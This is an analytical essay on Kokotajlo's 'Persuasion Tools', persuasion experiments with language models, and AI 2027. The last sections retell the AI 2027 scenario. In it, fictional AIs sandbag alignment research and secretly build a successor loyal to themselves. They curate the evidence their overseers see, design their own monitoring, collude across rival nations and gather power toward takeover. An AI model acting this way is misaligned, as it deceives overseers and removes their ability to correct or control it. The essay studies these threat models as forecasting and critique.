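# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Persuasion Tools" and the role of persuasion in AI 2027

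## The 2020 argument: how persuasion tools could weaken public reasoning without AGI

"Persuasion tool" is Daniel Kokotajlo's term for any technology that helps its user change what people believe, value or do. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that such tools could damage a society's ability to reason together long before anyone builds an AI with general intelligence or goals of its own. In that argument, people use AI to persuade whole populations, and small gains in skill are enough to do the damage. AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, instead follows an AI that gains power largely by advising and lobbying a small number of officials. This AI pursues its own ends and is far more capable than the officials it persuades.

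Kokotajlo posted *Persuasion Tools* on 20 November 2020 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Its subtitle was "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" He was then working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, whose copy of the post replaces "AGI" in the subtitle with "takeoff", the period when AI progress speeds up sharply. He had earlier left a PhD in philosophy to work at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. After the Center, he did governance research on scenario planning at OpenAI. He says he quit because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research organisation.

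People who worry about an AI takeover usually have in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They also assume that it is agentic, meaning that it has goals and plans towards them, and misaligned, meaning that those goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Kokotajlo asked whether something comparably bad could happen without either AGI or agency.

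His answer rests on an earlier post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which proposed that people who work on AI risk should plan around the point of no return, the moment after which they can no longer do much to reduce that risk. This may come years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still locked inside its developer's lab, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon release their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. The takeover might take years, but it is already too late to stop. People might also lose their influence gradually. When a reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some set of possible interventions, Kokotajlo agreed and said he meant the moment when a particular group loses most of the influence it has now.

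### Six kinds of tool

*Persuasion Tools* lists six kinds of tool, some of them fanciful. Two of them, analyzers and feeders, were in everyday use by 2020. Analyzers are the methods campaigns and advertisers use to find out what works, such as focus groups, demographic data, and A/B tests, which show two versions of a message to similar audiences to see which does better. Feeders are the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see. Kokotajlo includes search engines because they steer even people who go looking for answers. He thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than outright fake news, which makes feeders important.

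Weak chatbots already existed in 2020. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had appeared that year, and the Chinese companion chatbot Xiaoice was built to keep people talking. Kokotajlo imagined companies tuning such chatbots for engagement until they had millions of daily users, then retraining them to persuade those users that, say, a certain government is good or a certain conspiracy theory is false. A coach would instead advise its user on what to say next to a target, based on the conversation history and everything known about the target. Coaches were mostly a prospect in 2020, but in May 2021 Kokotajlo added a real case to the post, a *New York Times* tool that taught readers how to talk others into vaccination. He called it a worrying precedent, whatever the merits of the cause.

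The remaining two tools were speculative. Persuasion drugs would make a target more suggestible, perhaps just enough to help a coached dinner companion win their agreement. As evidence, Kokotajlo cited rumours about scopolamine and the familiar effects of alcohol. The "Imperius curse", named after the *Harry Potter* spell that makes its victim obey, would target AIs. An attacker would steal a copy of an AI and run huge numbers of experiments on it to find an input that makes it agree to a request or even change sides. Kokotajlo presumed that this would not work on people, because nobody can copy a human being and do the same. The rest of his argument does not depend on the Imperius curse and depends little on the drugs.

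### Cheaper tests and faster feedback

Kokotajlo starts from the claim that many strategies of persuasion are hard to pull off. He compares them to a complicated engine design, which may work very well but only after a great deal of refinement. A human persuader never gets enough attempts on similar people to refine such strategies, but software with access to millions of conversations does. In an example with invented numbers, the software has learned that a certain line of questions about machine consciousness leaves 90% of a demographic group flustered. If the persuader then makes sympathetic noises and changes the subject, half of the time the target goes along with an argument for machine rights a week later, against a baseline of 10%. By "room for growth," he means long, conditional sequences of moves like this one, which no individual could discover by trial and error.

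Engineers need a score to refine anything in this way. Kokotajlo claimed in 2020 that language models supply one, because they can easily measure even a user's ideology. He built on this in his August 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*. A later assessment of its predictions, *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*, quotes the passage in which models learn from random polling on whether a piece of content moves people towards "opinion X". In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said he had basically missed on AI propaganda, which had happened less than he feared. He kept "huge error bars" because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. He also named a technical obstacle, which is that a company would have to measure whether its users were being influenced and then train on that signal. The 2020 post conflates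 inferring a user's politics from their messages with detecting whether a conversation changed their politics, which is much harder.

None of these tools requires AGI. Most already existed in weak form, and Kokotajlo saw no reason they couldn't improve gradually. Even a model that can't hold a good conversation might be useful for coaching a human persuader, since it would only need to predict the target's reactions and suggest a few options. He added that some tools may be undeveloped because people found the work too costly, risky or immoral. For example, hardly anyone has searched for persuasion drugs, outside a few cases such as MKULTRA, the CIA's mind-control programme. If the cost falls far enough, somebody tries, and early success attracts richer imitators, a situation he calls an overhang.

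Better persuasion tools would do little harm if defences kept pace, and Kokotajlo grants that defences have also been improving as people learn to recognise propaganda. But he thinks the tools may improve faster than the defences, because an automated system can learn constantly and from the entire population, whereas past propagandists relied on noisy, delayed feedback.

Kokotajlo also appeals to history. The balance between weapons and armour has swung back and forth over the centuries, so a similar swing between persuasion and its defences would not be strange. He mentions that some people have suggested the printing press helped to cause Europe's religious wars and radio assisted the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. This is thin evidence, because he doesn't argue for these suggestions. When a reader replied that new media seem to become more truthful with time, he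 admitted he had no idea whether the good effects of print and radio outweighed the bad. He also offered no measurement to support his impression of the internet. It seemed to him that, despite search engines, Wikipedia and forums, collective epistemology (how well a community as a whole finds out what is true and notices its problems) had got worse over the previous decade or so.

### Fewer and stronger ideologies

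In the part of the argument he considered most important, Kokotajlo describes the world's ideas as an ecosystem of memes, which spread from mind to mind by copying. Some keep to a niche, some expand and some die out. Ideologies have a large influence in this ecosystem, and he expects the people behind some of them to use persuasion tools to recruit outsiders and to fortify their own members against rival views. A community's chat logs and emails become valuable because its leaders can use them to strengthen members' loyalty, and an opponent who obtains them can use them to break up the community.

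Kokotajlo thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to have equally good persuasion tools, though if they did, the balance between ideologies might not change. Bigger movements have more money and data to build better tools, and the tools improve with use, so an early lead tends to grow. Central control of the message also leaves less room for schisms. He concludes that the world would probably soon have fewer ideologies, each more powerful and more internally uniform.

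The advantage need not be large. Kokotajlo says that an analyzer which gives a movement's memes a 10% higher replication rate would be a big deal, as would a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed. He does no arithmetic, but the 10% figure is easy to work through as an illustration. Take two ideas with equally many followers. In each round of spreading, one following multiplies by some factor, and the other by a factor 10% larger. After n rounds the favoured idea leads by 1.1ⁿ to 1:

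| Rounds | Lead of the favoured idea | Its share of the two followings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | about 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 20 | about 6.7 to 1 | 87% |

Real leads would be smaller than the formula gives. An idea runs out of new people to reach, and those who remain have already resisted it, so growth slows and the gap stops widening. Rivals also buy tools. If the other side gains 8% per round, the lead after 20 rounds is only about 1.4 to 1, and if it gains the full 10%, there is no lead. The result also depends on what "replication rate" means. Suppose followers stay put, each wins over 0.2 new people per round, and the tool improves only recruiting, by 10%. Then the following grows by a factor of 1.22 per round instead of 1.20, and the lead after 20 rounds is again about 1.4 to 1. The formula also doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which could be a day for a slogan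 and a generation for a religion.

Kokotajlo later softened his claim about the number of ideologies. A reader pointed out that the number could stay about the same while each ideology became "stickier", harder to leave and harder to argue with, and that this alone would leave fewer sources that people on several sides trust. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a good point and that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasize the change in number. The revision helps his case, because the damage to public reasoning then doesn't depend on a few ideologies absorbing the rest.

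Kokotajlo considers it possible but not probable that the side that is right would win more often if every side of a dispute had powerful software for making arguments. He argues that two decades of the internet and big data have not had that effect. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that science, business, the stock market and sports betting seem to him to reward truth on the whole, while religion and politics do not. He leaves open the possibility that people could help truth win more often in some domains by setting the rules of debate.

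### An earlier point of no return

Conflict between strong ideologies does harm, and Kokotajlo mentions religious wars, gulags and genocides. Even without such violence, strong ideologies lead people to suppress science, refuse compromises and treat every question as one side's gain and the other's loss. This makes a society worse at noticing and solving problems, including the risk from AI. He therefore calls persuasion tools an existential risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. He thinks the decline in problem-solving would be almost as bad if it affected only the people who work on AI risk, or only those they need to convince.

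A very short story by Jack Clark, appended to the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy, shows how the damage might look from inside. A general's staff sees online criticism of a government rule and uses machine-written posts from fake accounts to start a three-sided quarrel that nobody can win. The criticism turns into an argument about how rules get made. That evening the general's daughters, who have been reading the quarrel, say they are not sure they trust the laws any more. The operation makes a common conversation harder without winning anyone over to the government's view. Kokotajlo concedes that such methods may not strictly count as persuasion tools, but he expects them to grow stronger alongside those tools.

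Persuasion tools bring the point of no return forward by shortening the time in which anyone can do something about dangerous AI, even though they do not make that AI arrive sooner. Kokotajlo had already sketched the extreme case, in which AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but politics has become so tribal that there is no hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. In that sketch, the tools have "destroyed" collective epistemology in the places that count. The milder decline he expected in *Persuasion Tools* would bring the point of no return forward by an unknown amount, which he did not try to estimate.

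### How much Kokotajlo claimed

Kokotajlo marked the post as speculation and said he did not think AI-powered propaganda was likely to drive the world insane. He expected gradual progress in persuasion tools, improving defences, and a real but not massive decline in society's ability to reason. He did not rule out something worse, especially if AI developed over years instead of arriving suddenly. He gave a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment, the work of giving AIs the goals their developers intend. He doubted that he and his colleagues could do much to prevent it, since plenty of people were already raising the alarm about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms. But he wanted someone to look into it more thoroughly, because the best AI policy may depend on how well society reasons.

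The post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency", goes further than this. A reader objected that the post describes a risk factor, or a way for some humans to concentrate power, and that an AI without goals has no reason to take over anything. Kokotajlo replied that the phrase had been a mistake in retrospect, but he partly defended it with a thought experiment. He first described an AGI that conquers the world purely by persuading people to serve it, which he said would still be an AI takeover even though the soldiers, managers and engineers are all human. He then replaced the AGI with a persuasion tool that some people set, as a joke, to make its users want as many paperclips as possible. They try it on themselves, it works, and they keep using it so that they never change their minds. Humans now do the planning too, but the values they impose on the world come from a machine.

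Kokotajlo called the paperclip version "super unrealistic". In the realistic version, people use such tools on themselves to believe more firmly what they already believe. Since nobody's beliefs are entirely true, this also strengthens their false beliefs. He thought it fair to call this an AI takeover, though "a non-central case", and said that he did not care about the terminology. But the label obscures the fact that people choose the creed and decide to keep using the tool. The outcome doesn't depend on an AI's goals, so a perfectly aligned persuasion tool, one that does exactly what its owner asks, would have the same effect.

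## Objections to the 2020 argument, and what experiments on AI persuasion show

Most readers who replied to *Persuasion Tools* accepted that AI would get better at persuading. They disagreed about which ideas would benefit, whether true ideas would be among them, and how easily people can be persuaded. In 2020 there was little data to settle these questions. Large experiments have since measured how much talking with a chatbot shifts political opinions, and they support some steps of Kokotajlo's argument much better than others.

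### Which ideas gain from better persuasion

In a long comment that set AI aside almost entirely, one reader of the post called values "attractive" if they tend to win when ideas compete for followers. The commenter argued that the most attractive values after a technological change will probably resemble the most attractive ones before it, so those values are already common. Even where they were rare, somebody would introduce them, because when two sides compete for a person's loyalty, one of them gains by pushing that person towards more attractive values. A group that tried to spread a wish for paperclips, as in Kokotajlo's thought experiment, would lose to groups with a more appealing message.

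Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips and accepted that the underlying issue was competition between ideas. But he doubted that ideas adapt fast enough for the common ones to be the attractive ones. Biological evolution takes at least thousands of years to catch up with a new environment. Ideas replicate far faster, but technological change is accelerating, and the environment may eventually change faster than well-adapted ideas can appear and spread. He admitted that he didn't know the mathematics. Even in a stable environment, he saw no reason to expect attractive values to be good ones, since most conflicts are not zero-sum and the most attractive creeds could leave both sides worse off.

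The commenter also argued that persuasion is not a special case, because any change in how people deliberate affects which values win, and education also makes people better at arguing. In the commenter's view, what matters is how fast persuasion improves relative to the other skills that shape the future. Kokotajlo replied that persuasion tools are already here and favour the ideologies of whoever controls the technology platforms. He guessed that the internet had mattered more than any recent change in education. Neither offered a measurement. If the commenter is right, persuasion tools mostly strengthen ideologies that already have many followers, which is close to the outcome Kokotajlo called realistic. This also fits his concession to another reader that ideologies may get better at keeping their followers without becoming fewer.

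Another reader asked what Kokotajlo meant by improving defences, and could think of only two that would work in the long run. People could build AIs that tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones, which would require solving very hard philosophical problems, or they could retreat into a bubble of trusted people and AIs and block everything else. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run, but hoped that debate, searchable records of conversations and tools like Wikipedia would help in the nearer future. The bubble is an awkward defence for his argument because it protects people from manipulation by making their beliefs harder to change. If people feared persuasion tools, a society could lose much of its common conversation this way even if the tools hardly worked.

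### Whether the truth gains

The reader who thought that new media grow more truthful with time argued that a few political actors control a new medium at first, but then more voices enter, some of them moderate, and a slow public debate begins. This debate favours the truth because people want to know what is true and find it convincing. The reader expected social media to develop the same way. Kokotajlo asked when these more reasonable voices would arrive, given that almost the whole world was already on social media. The reader suggested that some factions had learned to use it earlier than others and that the imbalance would fade.

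Research on language models has since supplied evidence for both of them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by such models, describes work by Costello and colleagues in which a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, partly because it had information about obscure versions of each theory and the usual counterarguments. Few human opponents could match that. But a model can also use its fluency to mislead people. *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025) reported an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers. (Jack Clark, whose short story accompanies Kokotajlo's post, co-founded Anthropic.) An advantage at both does not favor true claims, so the outcome depends on who deploys the model and what they ask it to argue, which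 is roughly what Kokotajlo feared.

### Whether people are hard to fool

Kokotajlo listed Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* among the things he would read if he investigated the subject further. Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues that people are much less gullible than they seem. He reasons that humans depend on what others tell them, so people who believed anything would have been easy to exploit, and we therefore evolved to check messages against what we already think and to weigh the speaker's competence and motives. He reads the record as showing that propaganda, election campaigns and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and that they work best when the audience already wanted to hear the message.

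Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same evolutionary argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. If easy tricks for manipulating strangers existed, our ancestors would have evolved resistance to them. Barnes added that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and that the measured effects of propaganda were small, around one or two percentage points of vote share. Barnes also distinguished beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess to show which group they belong to. A conspiracy theory professed for that reason may spread easily but have little effect on what people do, although some will come to take it seriously and act on it.

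Barnes still thought the danger was real, because past propagandists never had much time with each person. Friends and partners probably influence us far more than adverts do, and an AI could spend as many hours with a person as a friend does. After some months, a companion bot might have about as much influence on its user's opinions as a charismatic and opinionated spouse. An assistant could win trust more quietly, by being right about everyday matters its user can check. The user would then start to rely on it for matters they can't check, and eventually let it filter their news. In estimates Barnes called "very made-up", each of these had a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. Barnes gave a 15% chance to a third possibility, an AI that could win the trust of people who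 had been warned it might be lying to them.

Barnes also explains how stickiness could reinforce itself. Once people fear that a rival group's AI might manipulate them or their children, they have a reason to block any material that doesn't match their own ideology. Barnes judged the whole threat to be perhaps ten times smaller than that from more standard AI alignment failures.

Kokotajlo welcomed the post but thought it dwelt on exotic cases. He offered a more ordinary scenario, set in 2026 and without impressive chatbots, in which one censor with AI assistance does work that used to take hundreds or thousands of people. Slanted media also becomes twice as effective. If an hour a week of it used to move someone two percentile points along the ideological spectrum, it now moves them four. He considered such a world "really dangerous". However, he made up the two-point figure for illustration.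 If Mercier is right that propaganda ordinarily has close to zero effect, doubling that effect makes little difference.

### How far a conversation moves people

The most detailed measurements come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* later published. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant used a 100-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 language models that had been told to argue for a particular position on that issue, and then rated the statements again. The researchers compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants only had to stay for two turns to get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns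 and nine minutes.

A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points on average, the larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. These points measure how strongly people agreed, so a ten-point shift does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. The reported difference between a message and a conversation implies that a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points and a conversation with it by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

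Effects of this size are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim that nobody changes their mind. In one of his replies, Kokotajlo guessed that even single-digit effects on various measures would have a big impact on society, and these effects are at least that large. But his claim about ideologies concerned how fast they spread, and the experiments did not track whether participants passed their opinions on to others. A person who agrees a little more with a policy on rail fares after a chat may never mention it to anyone.

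The experiments also bear on his claim that persuasion has a lot of "room for growth", because the researchers varied the models and their instructions:

| What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a written message | 3.60 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Open models with a system that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
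| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimated trend) | 1.59 |
| Commercial models with the same reply-picking system | 0.63 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The reply-picking system is a small working version of the feedback loop in Kokotajlo's post. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the system chose the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers got around the measurement problem Kokotajlo had named by asking people for their views before and after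 the conversation. This method is cheap. If participants earned $20 an hour and each conversation took ten minutes, as Barnes assumed, 56,283 conversations would cost less than $200,000.

The best strategy in the experiments was to present many facts, which is much less subtle than the long, tailored sequences of moves that Kokotajlo had imagined. Each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions. Personal information never added more than one point, whether the researchers put it in the instructions or used it in training. Telling a model to use moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, or deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic conversation, worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. The evidence for hidden tricks that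 only big data can find is weak so far, but a nine-minute chat can't rule out that slower, more intricate strategies would work over weeks. The researchers also regard their reply-picking result as a lower bound, since the system could choose only among replies written under the same instruction.

This also partly supports Mercier's view, since people who respond to evidence are not simply gullible. But participants had little chance to check the evidence during a nine-minute chat. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than its predecessor, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The false claims themselves do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told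 a large Llama model to make information up, it produced more false claims and was no more convincing. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. Either way, the result is bad for collective epistemology, because the settings that change the most minds also leave people with more false information.

The researchers estimated a maximum effect of 15.9 points when they combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the estimate was 26.5 points. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

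Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested choices with higher stakes. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election, and they ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. Conversations of only three to five rounds changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video advertising typically does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The models' errors were not evenly spread, so two sides using the same model might not mislead people equally. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what models "know" and spread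 uneven inaccuracies even when the models are told to stay truthful.

### From the experiment to a society

Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more guarded than they would be at home, but they had also agreed to the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues consider attention perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, because long, fact-heavy political conversations work best and few people may seek them out. Feeds don't have this problem, since people already spend hours on them. But a feed influences people by selecting what they see over months or years, and an experiment with a single conversation can't measure that effect.

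In these experiments only one side had a persuader. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that AI arguments for the two sides of a question will cancel out. Kokotajlo answered that the tools would be unevenly distributed, and the evidence on this is mixed. A model small enough to run on a laptop did as well as a leading commercial one after cheap extra training, which suggests that minor movements could afford good tools. Yet the difference between two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the gain from the reply-picking system, and only OpenAI knew how it had trained them. A group with private access to such training methods would have a real advantage.

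The step Kokotajlo thought most realistic, in which people use persuasion tools to strengthen what they already believe, has the least evidence behind it. Both teams measured how far people moved towards a position someone else had chosen, and in the UK experiments those who disagreed at the start moved the most, by an average of 15.2 points compared with 9.4 for all participants. Taken alone, this suggests that chatbots loosen people's attachment to their views. Ideological groups could prevent that by keeping rival chatbots away from their members, as Barnes expected, but a survey experiment can't test this because it depends on what institutions and families do. Barnes also pointed out that chatbots can strengthen people's beliefs without any ideology being involved, because a company that trains its chatbot on customer approval will tend to get one that tells people what they want to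 hear and reinforces their misconceptions.

### What the 2021 forecast got right

*What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's year-by-year story of his median expectation, gave dates to many of these ideas. In it, AI-powered propaganda grows steadily stronger through the mid-2020s despite a patchwork of badly enforced rules, and people look back on 2021 as a time of less censorship and polarisation. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for everyday help, and many come to treat them as friends.

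The part about chatbots has held up very well, though Kokotajlo was not confident of it. A few months after the story appeared, a reader reviewing *Persuasion Tools* tried to turn it into predictions, including that more than 100 million people in Western countries would use chatbots every week and that some government would be found to have spent over $1 billion on automated propaganda. Kokotajlo replied that he had been thinking of about five years, not one or two. He was unsure whether any government would ever spend that much or whether chatbots would ever become a big deal. He thought other kinds of persuasion tools were better than chatbots and might always be.

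By the spring of 2025, researchers could build a chatbot that moved political opinions by ten points, and could improve a small one for very little money. The technology Kokotajlo had predicted had more or less arrived. His forecast about propaganda missed because, as far as anyone can tell, he overestimated how quickly people would use that technology on the public.

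## How the AI wins over officials in AI 2027

Kokotajlo originally planned for *What 2026 Looks Like* to continue through AGI and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he "basically chickened out" when the story reached 2027. By that point in the story, AI had begun to automate AI research, and everything had become so uncertain that he deleted the last chapter. AI 2027 is his second attempt. Its main persuader is an AI pursuing its own goals, unlike the tools in the 2020 post.

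The scenario came out on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a story. According to the introduction to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, they wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show how things might go better from roughly the same starting point. They recommend neither ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, an official of the kind they write about, has read the scenario.

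Lifland recalled on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions since. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. By this they mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than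 on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the scenario, such an AI arrives in August 2027. They changed their minds because an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, implied that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and give no reason to think that officials would trust it in the way the story describes.

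### The race ending

In AI 2027, the fictional leading AI company, OpenBrain, lacks public support while the important decisions are being made. When it releases a model in July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4, OpenBrain's AI researcher, is misaligned, and 20% of Americans come to see AI as the country's most important problem. The mass propaganda in the story comes from Chinese and Russian bots and feeds the backlash against AI.

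Trust grows inside the company first. From June, OpenBrain uses an earlier model, Agent-3, to help with strategy, including its relations with the government. Staff are sceptical initially but defer to the model more as its short-term advice proves good. This resembles the quiet route to trust that Barnes described. The President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient.

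After the leak, the government and OpenBrain set up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, but their evidence is circumstantial. Other researchers and executives point this out and add that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

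Agent-4 does none of the arguing. It has supplied very fast research but deliberately done poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. The officials already wanted to stay ahead of China, and the CEO's compromise lets them do that and feel careful, so they leave Agent-4 free to design its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 secretly builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals.

In November, Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees evidence that builds trust and none that would alarm it. It also offers prototypes of what it could do with more freedom: run power plants better, invent profitable products, get OpenBrain through the federal bureaucracy and help the military against China. The members have read the warnings, so this looks like the hardest of Barnes's cases, an AI that wins over people who know it may be lying. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) considers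 it fairly easy, because the committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. By the story's own dates, though, the committee is at most two months old, so there has been little time for anything to go wrong. The members give Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas and keep a monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed.

China then asks for a pause. Its leader fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions, and most of the American public favours talks. In what may be the most important decision in the story, the President sides with OpenBrain's leaders, who need only ask him why he would stop while he is winning. Humans make this argument, and the AI's contribution is the American lead, which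 has grown from two months to three. The rivalry with China was a reason to continue in October, when the lead was too small to risk by stopping, and it still is now that the lead is larger.

In December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video as a charming avatar and works like the best employee they have ever had, at a hundred times human speed. As politicians usually do, they want to understand complicated issues, get things done and beat their rivals. Nearly all of them talk to it for hours a day, and they soon depend on it so heavily that losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Officials who refuse to use it lose to competitors who use it.

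The officials give up independent judgement and a great deal of information. Copies of Agent-5 share what they learn, so within a few months the AI knows nearly everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the government. It tilts its advice by playing down arguments against its own interests. It also trades favours, for example by telling one official that a certain senator might cooperate in return for help with a project. It mostly follows the rules, because people could still switch it off if an open coup went wrong. A few critics notice that it is gathering power, but they have no proof, and other people remember earlier AI scares that came to nothing.

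AI 2027 says this December was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. In the terms of Kokotajlo's earlier post, it is the point of no return. It passes during a cheerful holiday season, more than two years before the AIs kill almost everyone.

By mid-2028 Agent-5 is superintelligent, and officials almost always approve the major decisions it brings to them. It convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, and promises that within months the US can have weapons to resist them. The commanders are uneasy about taking humans out of military decisions, but they speed up Agent-5's deployment because they are more afraid of losing, and it has been by far their best strategist in every wargame. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, so each country's build-up seems to confirm the other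 country's AI's warnings. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese AIs have agreed to support each other against the humans.

The public comes round only in 2028, when OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to everyone. People lose their jobs, but politicians advised by Agent-5 handle the change so well and so generously that most workers are happy to be replaced. Many of the remaining sceptics soften after long conversations with Agent-5.

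### The "Superpersuasion" note

In a note headed "Superpersuasion", Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are not claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything, but they don't rule it out. They point to the AI Box experiment, a game associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The second player only has to keep refusing to win, yet some have lost. This is weak evidence about officials, because giving in has no consequences for the player beyond losing the game.

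According to the note, the story needs only "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", done very well. Agent-5 gives better advice than any other lobbyist and reacts faster. Many important people already believe it is trustworthy, and it can produce arguments and evidence for that belief very quickly. Officials also have other worries, such as voters, jobs and the opposition party. The note even claims that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist.

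That holds for some of the officials' concessions better than for others:

| What officials concede | What mainly secures it | Would a typical lobbyist's skill be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use of Agent-4 | Rivalry with China and inconclusive evidence | Yes, since humans make the case |
| More autonomy for Agent-5 | Control of the evidence and what members already believe | Yes, if the lobbyist also controlled the evidence |
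| No pause with China | The American lead | Yes, since humans make the case |
| Daily reliance on Agent-5 | Advice better than any human's | Only with the same advice to offer |
| Humans out of military decisions | Fear of China and success in wargames | Doubtful |

Eloquence does very little before December 2027, and even then charm matters less than usefulness. AI 2027 is therefore right that its plot doesn't depend on extraordinary eloquence. But it allows only Agent-5's political skills to be ordinary, and leaves it with superhuman intelligence, speed and access to the company's internal messages. Even this may concede too much, because AI 2027 includes strategy among the skills that could be ordinary, and the military trusts Agent-5 partly because it is such a good strategist. "Strategy" may refer only to political strategy here.

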